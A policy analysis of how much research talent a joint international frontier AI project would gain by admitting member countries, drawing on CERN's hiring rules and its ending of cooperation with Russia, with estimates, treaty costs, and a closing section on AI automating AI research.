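Most of the talent that CERN appears to gain when a country joins is also talent that its own membership rule had kept out. Indians could not apply for ordinary staff jobs before 2017 because CERN reserved those jobs for members' nationals, a rule it could have changed at any time. It reserves the jobs because member states want a return on their money. If a joint AI project adopted the same rule, each new member would bring in researchers whom the project had previously turned away.

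Full members also want their share of jobs. CERN's staff rules require the director-general to seek as fair a distribution of nationalities as possible. In *The shift to Conscious hiring at CERN*, a presentation to CERN staff, James Purvis (2024) quotes a warning from Fabiola Gianotti, then the director-general, that several governments had openly said their support for the laboratory's next giant collider "might be contingent upon an improvement in their personnel returns". The presentation asks hiring departments to include candidates from under-represented states at each stage of selection. Competition for jobs at CERN is still strong enough that this may do little harm. A frontier AI project that needed a few dozen exceptional people would suffer more if it had to consider nationality when hiring them.

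### When CERN ended cooperation with Russia

Most people who do research at CERN are not its employees. About 17,000 researchers around the world take part, mostly from their own universities and laboratories. A researcher's institute needs an agreement with CERN, but the researcher does not need to come from a member state. Americans are among the largest groups of users, although the United States has never been a member state.

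Russia was an observer at CERN, and its institutes took part under a renewable five-year cooperation agreement. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases* (2024) describes how the relationship ended. CERN suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In spring 2023, the teams running the experiments decided to leave the names of Russian institutes off their papers. In December 2023, the CERN Council, which represents the member states, voted not to renew the agreement, and it expired on 30 November 2024. CERN's agreement with Belarus had ended that June.

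The Council's decision applied to institutes. *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*, from World Nuclear News, quotes the Council's resolution, which affirmed that the measures would not affect scientists of Russian nationality at other institutes. CERN repeated this in its own announcement. The decision therefore allowed a Russian citizen at the University of Bologna to continue her work, but not an Italian citizen employed by an institute in Novosibirsk.

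Some scientists took advantage of this. In September 2024 a CERN spokesman estimated that about 90 Russians had moved to other laboratories and could continue their work, while just under 500 people still worked for Russian institutes, according to The Moscow Times' *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted When Europe Lab CERN Cuts Russia* (2024). Swissinfo's *CERN to expel 500 Russian scientists from November 30* puts the number who had moved at around 100. The day before the agreement expired, The Swiss Times' *Cern ends cooperation with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024) reported that fewer than 350 remained at Russian institutes. These rounded figures suggest that CERN kept roughly one in six of the affected scientists and lost most of the others, though they do not show what happened to everyone who was no longer counted.

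Most of these physicists lived in Russia and worked on CERN's data from there, a spokeswoman told Chemistry World. To stay in the experiments, those in Russia had to find a job abroad, get a visa and perhaps relocate their families, which helps explain why more did not move. Those who managed it probably included many who already lived near Geneva or had strong contacts in other countries.

CERN made one large exception, keeping its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, north of Moscow, because that institute is an international organisation with several member states. Critics objected that it is on Russian soil and depends heavily on Russian money. The rule could therefore apply to one Russian physicist but not to another who lived an hour away and might have worked on the same detector.

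CERN could treat individuals this generously because its work is open. It publishes its results, requires no security clearances and has little for a spy to steal, so it could accept a Russian researcher as soon as they moved to Bologna. A secret AI project could not do the same, because moving from Tsinghua to a laboratory in Toronto would make a Chinese researcher hardly any easier to vet. An open project, or the unclassified part of a secret one, could adopt CERN's rule and judge people by their employer. It could then break with a government and still keep any of that country's citizens who were able and willing to move.

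## How much talent would each country's membership add, and at what price?

A joint AI project's gain from admitting a country depends on how many strong researchers the country has, where they live and how many of them the project could have hired anyway. A simple sum combines these factors:

Added talent = A × (j − h) + R × g

- *A* is the number of top researchers who work in the country.
- *h* is the share of them the project could hire without the country's membership.
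- *j* is the share who would take part if the country joined, whether they moved or worked from home.
- *R* is the number of the country's citizens who already work in the host country.
- *g* is the share of those citizens who would gain access to closed work because their country had joined.

The first half of the sum covers researchers still in their home country, and the second half covers those who have left. Subtracting *h* removes people like the Londoner who would have taken the job anyway. *R* excludes anyone who has become an American citizen, since they no longer need their birth country's help.

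Nobody has measured *h*, *j* or *g*, and *R* has to be partly estimated. The calculation can't predict how many people would come, but it can show how much each assumption affects the result.

### How many researchers work in each country?

The best figures for *A* come from a chart in The Economist of authors at the December 2025 NeurIPS conference. The bank MUFG, which reprints the largest numbers, says they count first authors by where they work. The first author of a machine-learning paper has usually done most of the work and is often a doctoral student. The papers The Economist sampled had six or seven authors each, so the chart leaves out most of the people involved and is better for comparing countries than for counting potential recruits.

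The table sets these counts beside Zeki's much broader count of AI authors and inventors, which Stanford HAI publishes.

| Country | NeurIPS first authors, 2025 | AI authors and inventors (Zeki), 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2,152 | Not covered |
| United States | 1,810 | 220,520 |
| South Korea | 244 | 5,960 |
| United Kingdom | 230 | 34,370 |
| Germany | 210 | 48,520 |
| Canada | 140 | 31,450 |
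| Australia | 86 | 14,540 |
| Japan | 76 | 6,280 |
| Netherlands | 37 | 13,960 |
| India | 28 | 50,460 |
| New Zealand | 1 | Not listed |

The eight countries that Forethought proposes as founders alongside the United States have 1,024 first authors in total, a little over half the American number. Two thirds of those 1,024 work in South Korea, Britain or Germany, and one works in New Zealand.

A project that chose its members for their researchers would have a different list of members. Singapore has 157 first authors, Switzerland 129 and France 103, each more than Australia, Japan or the Netherlands. Forethought would let the first three buy in later, but as non-founding members they could not take part in the founders' separate vote on major decisions.

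Some of the researchers in these counts already work for American companies. Britain's 230 presumably include people at Google DeepMind in London. If the project gave its development work to Google, which Forethought's plan allows, those people could work for the project whether or not Britain joined.

### Britain, India and China

*R* has to be estimated from the origins of researchers at American institutions. About 35% took their first degree in China. India's share was 11% in 2019 and has probably fallen since, so 10% is a reasonable guess. For Britain, 4% seems about right, given that all of Europe supplied 11% in 2019. If a fifth of each group have become American, the 1,810 first authors in the United States include roughly 500 Chinese citizens, 150 Indians and 60 Britons. The naturalised fraction should be fairly low because first authors tend to be young.

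The other terms depend on how secret the project is. In an open project, which would treat foreigners much as AI companies do today, *g* is zero because there is no closed work to gain access to. In a secret project, which would classify most of its work, *h* is close to zero because a foreigner without her government's backing can rarely get permission to do the job. The percentages in the table are guesses.

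| State and project | h | j | g | Gain at home | Gain in the US | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, open | 15% | 20% | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Britain, secret | 1% | 15% | 50% | 32 | 30 | 62 |
| India, open | 20% | 25% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| India, secret | 0 | 10% | 20% | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| China, open | 3% | 10% | 0 | 151 | 0 | 151 |
| China, secret | 0 | 1% | 1% | 22 | 5 | 27 |

Britain's membership adds little talent to an open project. The five-percentage-point gap between *h* and *j* represents people who would refuse to work for an American project but would work for one in which Britain had a stake. In a secret project, the gain is about five times as large and comes almost equally from researchers in Britain and Britons in America.

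These totals depend heavily on the guesses. A secret project would gain 11 people if membership raised participation in Britain by two percentage points and opened closed work to a tenth of the Britons in America, but 146 if it raised participation by 40 points and opened the work to nine tenths of them.

For India, nearly all the gain comes from people who have already left. Even if all 28 first authors in India joined a secret project, they would be fewer than the 30 Indians in the United States who would gain access. Membership would add more people from India itself than from the United States only if *g* were below about 2%. A value of 20% for *g* may be too high. The United States and India have had a general security agreement since 2002, but American officials would trust Indian vetting less than British vetting, and India's records contain little about the adult life of an engineer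 who left at 22. If *g* were 5%, Indian membership would add about ten people.

Most of the talent that China's membership would add comes from researchers working in China, because there are so many of them. Each extra percentage point of participation there would add 22 people, while each extra point of access for Chinese citizens in America would add five. The open project would gain 151 people if Beijing stopped its companies from training frontier models independently and let some of their staff work for the project. If 30% of researchers in China took part instead of 10%, the gain would be about 580, more than all the first authors in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. But an American-led secret project would probably admit no Chinese citizens to closed work, in which case Chinese membership would add no one.

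China's figure for *A* is also rising the fastest. The Economist calculates that, if the trend of the past decade continues, top researchers based in China could outnumber those based in America by two to one by 2028. Students make up 47% of China's active AI researchers and about 30% of those in the West, according to figures The Economist cites from the data firm Digital Science.

Membership looks more valuable for a secret project mainly because secrecy first excludes so many researchers already in the United States. About 65% of the authors at American institutions took their first degrees abroad. If a fifth of those have become American citizens, restricting the work to citizens would exclude about 940 of the 1,810 first authors in the United States. If all eight of Forethought's other founding countries then joined, responded as Britain does in the table, and had 150 citizens already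 working in America, the project would gain about 220 people, less than a quarter of the number it had lost. A host that mainly wanted talent would do better to classify less of the work than to admit more allies.

The sum counts a second-year doctoral student the same as someone who has led the training of a frontier model. It leaves out Americans who would join only an international project, though Forethought thinks there may be some, and foreigners who would quit a purely American one. It also leaves out people who would change citizenship to qualify, such as an Indian engineer who moves to Toronto and becomes Canadian.

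### A broader count

India ranks far behind Britain at NeurIPS but has more AI authors and inventors than any other country that Zeki covers except the United States. Zeki counts 24 such people for each NeurIPS first author in South Korea, about 150 in Britain and about 1,800 in India.

With Zeki's numbers, researchers in India would make up 43% of India's gain, compared with 9% on the NeurIPS count. The same ten-point rise in participation at home would bring in about 5,000 people, slightly more than in Britain. The estimate of *R* starts from Pal and colleagues' analysis of public profiles, which found that Indian graduates are 19% of technical AI professionals in the United States. If the same share held for Zeki's 220,520 people there, and a fifth had naturalised, about 33,500 would still be Indian citizens, and 6,700 of them would gain access to closed work.

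Counting only people with doctorates narrows the difference between the two measures. Of the people Zeki counts, 18.5% in India and 51.1% in Britain have a doctorate, or about 9,300 and 17,600 people. Britain therefore leads again, but by less than two to one instead of eight to one.

Neither count is a good measure of experience in building large models. Stanford HAI's index also lists the "notable" AI models that each country released in 2025, as chosen by the research group Epoch AI. The United States had 50, China 30, South Korea five, and Britain and Canada one each. India and Forethought's other proposed founders do not appear in the chart. Britain's figure is probably too low, since Google released 12 notable models and Google DeepMind is headquartered in London.

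Which count is more useful depends on the job. NeurIPS authorship is a fair sign that someone can develop a new training method. A frontier project also needs many engineers to prepare data, keep thousands of chips running and test the results, and India has many people who could do that. But an open project could hire most of them through an office in Bengaluru, as American companies already do, so *h* would be high and Indian membership would add little. Zeki's count strengthens the case for admitting India only if the project is secret and the United States is willing to put a secret site there. The second condition seems unlikely.

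### What membership would cost the host

Forethought's draft treaty would give the United States 52% of the equity and the other eight founders a combined 15%. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves would share 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Founders would pay for the project in proportion to their equity.

Major decisions would need two thirds of the vote and the consent of two thirds of the founders, but the draft is somewhat unclear about how to count the vote. If all the equity counts, the nine founders together have 67%, barely enough, so almost any one of them could block a major decision until other countries had bought shares. If only the founders' own shares count at first, the United States starts with 78% of the vote and needs only the consent of five other founders. An American negotiator would want to settle this before signing, because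 if all the equity counts, the Netherlands could stop the United States from releasing a model.

The equity is expensive if talent is all the host gets for it. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Suppose the project cost that much and turned out to be worth twice as much. The eight allies would have invested $150 billion and would own shares worth $300 billion. If American investors had bought those shares instead, the $150 billion gain would have stayed in the United States. That is nearly $700 million for each of the 220 researchers in the estimate above. But the allies would also bring chip factories, chip-making machines and some legitimacy, which are the main reasons for admitting them.

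The drawbacks of sharing secrets are harder to measure. Forethought wants the project to encrypt its model weights, if that is technically possible, and give each founder one part, so that decrypting them would take two thirds of the founders acting together. This is much safer than giving every member a copy, because a spy who stole the Dutch part could not use it. But the United States could not decrypt its own project's model without at least five allies. It would also have to stop its companies from training frontier models outside the project, and the project would own everything it produced.

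Membership would also restrict the allies. They would need the project's permission to train any model above a computing threshold, set at 10^27 operations in the draft. Germany and the Netherlands, which are helping to launch the European laboratory EFAI, would have to ask permission if EFAI wanted to train a model that large. The restriction could increase the talent available to the joint project, since researchers who wanted to work at the frontier would have fewer other places to go.

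Forethought's draft doesn't reserve any jobs by nationality, but CERN's experience suggests that members would soon ask for some. Suppose a project had 1,000 research posts and set aside 15% for the eight allies, to match their equity. If their citizens would have won 100 posts in open competition, the project would have to hire 50 weaker candidates in place of 50 stronger ones. On the assumptions in the table, admitting all eight to an open project would add only about 50 people, so the loss of quality could cancel much of that gain.

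### Cheaper arrangements

A host could also choose an arrangement between hiring foreign researchers and admitting their countries as members. The table lists some of these and shows which part of the calculation each would change.

| Arrangement | Effect on the sum | What the host gives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty visa | Raises h | Reserved visas | No help with closed work |
| Secondment | Raises j for government scientists | Access for named people, who later go home | Few people, and hardly any who train frontier models |
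| Mutual clearance without a vote | Raises g, and raises j if there are secure sites abroad | Some secrets | No help with people who object to American control |
| Associate membership | Raises j, and possibly g | A smaller share of the results and of the decisions | May limit jobs by nationality, as at CERN |

A treaty visa makes it easier to hire an ally's researchers, which leaves less talent for full membership to add later. An ally that hopes to trade its researchers for votes therefore has a reason not to ask for such a visa.

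Mutual recognition of security clearances would probably deliver most of the gain, even without a vote for the partner country. In the worked example, British membership adds 12 people to an open project, all of whom wanted Britain to have a stake, and 62 to a secret one. If the same 12 are among the 62, the other 50 need only a clearance that the Americans accept and, if they stay in Britain, a secure place to work. The United States could offer both without giving Britain a vote or a share of the profits.

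Britain might reasonably refuse, because its security service would be working for a foreign project and it would lose some of its best researchers to secret jobs. The United States could offer it chips instead of votes. Belfield argues that access to advanced AI chips would be a key incentive for countries to join any of the institutions he proposes, including the allied project. A guaranteed supply might persuade Britain to vet a few dozen people, and the United States would give up no control over what the project builds. But chips would not satisfy an ally that feared having no influence over AGI.

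The F-35 fighter programme shows how much control a host can keep while its partners help pay. Eight countries joined the United States in developing the aircraft, at different levels according to how much they paid. Britain, the only partner at the top level, contributed about $2 billion. Partners could place staff in the American programme office, and their companies could compete for contracts. But in 2009 the United States refused to give any of them, including Britain, the aircraft's software source code. Allies will evidently pay a lot for a junior position, though AGI might matter more to a country's independence than fighter aircraft do.

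Associate membership would suit a country like India better than mutual clearance alone. India would get some return for its money and its vetting, and Indian citizens already in the United States could apply for closed work. Forethought also proposes a lower status for countries "in good standing" that refrain from training frontier models. They would get a share of the profits and access to some models, but no vote, and under the draft they would not have to provide any researchers.

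Secondment is the cheapest of these arrangements and the easiest to start. If Britain lent ten people from its AI Security Institute, they would be useful for the project's safety testing but would add little to its other work.

An ally could also combine a treaty visa, mutual clearance and a secondment scheme. Together these would reach nearly every Briton whom full membership could reach, except those who object to American control. Only a real share of power would satisfy them, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

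### If AI does the research

All these estimates assume that the project needs many human researchers, although AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports Google DeepMind's internal figures for September. AI produced 91.3% of code changes, but only 11.9% of the requests to merge new code went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the rest, people still chose the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote important parts.

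Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development from end to end, though AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. But a month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

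The 88% figure shows that people are still needed, but not how many. An engineer who used to write one program a week may now guide AI in writing ten. The figure also covers only code, which is just part of research.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found a larger effect at Anthropic, where its staff had unusually close access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and AI's own research probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating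 AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

AI is improving fastest at work that a computer can check. METR originally found that the length of task leading models could complete, measured by how long a person would need, doubled every four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with much longer tasks added and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the same METR update, the models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff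 considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

In a test closer to original research, Epoch AI asked recent models to discover a new training method as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. The test used only one human method for comparison, so a different choice might have given a different score.

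Real work inside companies also seems harder for AI than the benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the trend implies that AI can complete tasks 33 times as long as those it completes at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those it completes at Google.

As long as AI remains weaker at judgement, automation makes good human judgement more valuable. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 20 deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI does the other 80 days' work ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, 20 of them spent on judgement. Huxiu's article makes the same point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. A researcher who chooses better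 experiments therefore saves a larger fraction of the total time than before.

A joint project would therefore have less reason to recruit many capable engineers and more reason to find a few people with exceptional judgement. This weakens the case for counting talent as Zeki does, because the 50,460 people in India matter less if AI can do much of their work. Even the NeurIPS counts may be too broad. Needing fewer people also weakens the case for admitting a country to get its researchers, since a host that needs only thirty can afford to make each of them an extraordinary offer.

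Automation has the opposite effect on access. A researcher who may not use the project's best model loses much of the help her colleagues get from it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some idea of how much. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned people to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older model Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The test was small and covered only one well-defined task, so the gain on harder problems could be quite different.

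Fable 5 was one of the two models that the Commerce Department's June 2026 order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using. If a secret project likewise limited its foreign staff to older models, they might work at little more than half the speed of their American colleagues, even on tasks that involved no secrets. Raising *g*, the share who gain access, would then be worth more than the sum shows.

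Faster progress also leaves less time to negotiate. If AI research now moves twice as fast as it used to, a three-year delay like the one before the AUKUS export exemption would set a project back as much as a six-year delay once did. By the time a secure laboratory opened in Seoul or London under a treaty, AI might be doing much of the work the project had wanted researchers there to do. Citizens of allied countries who already work in American laboratories could start on closed work as soon as the host accepted their clearances.
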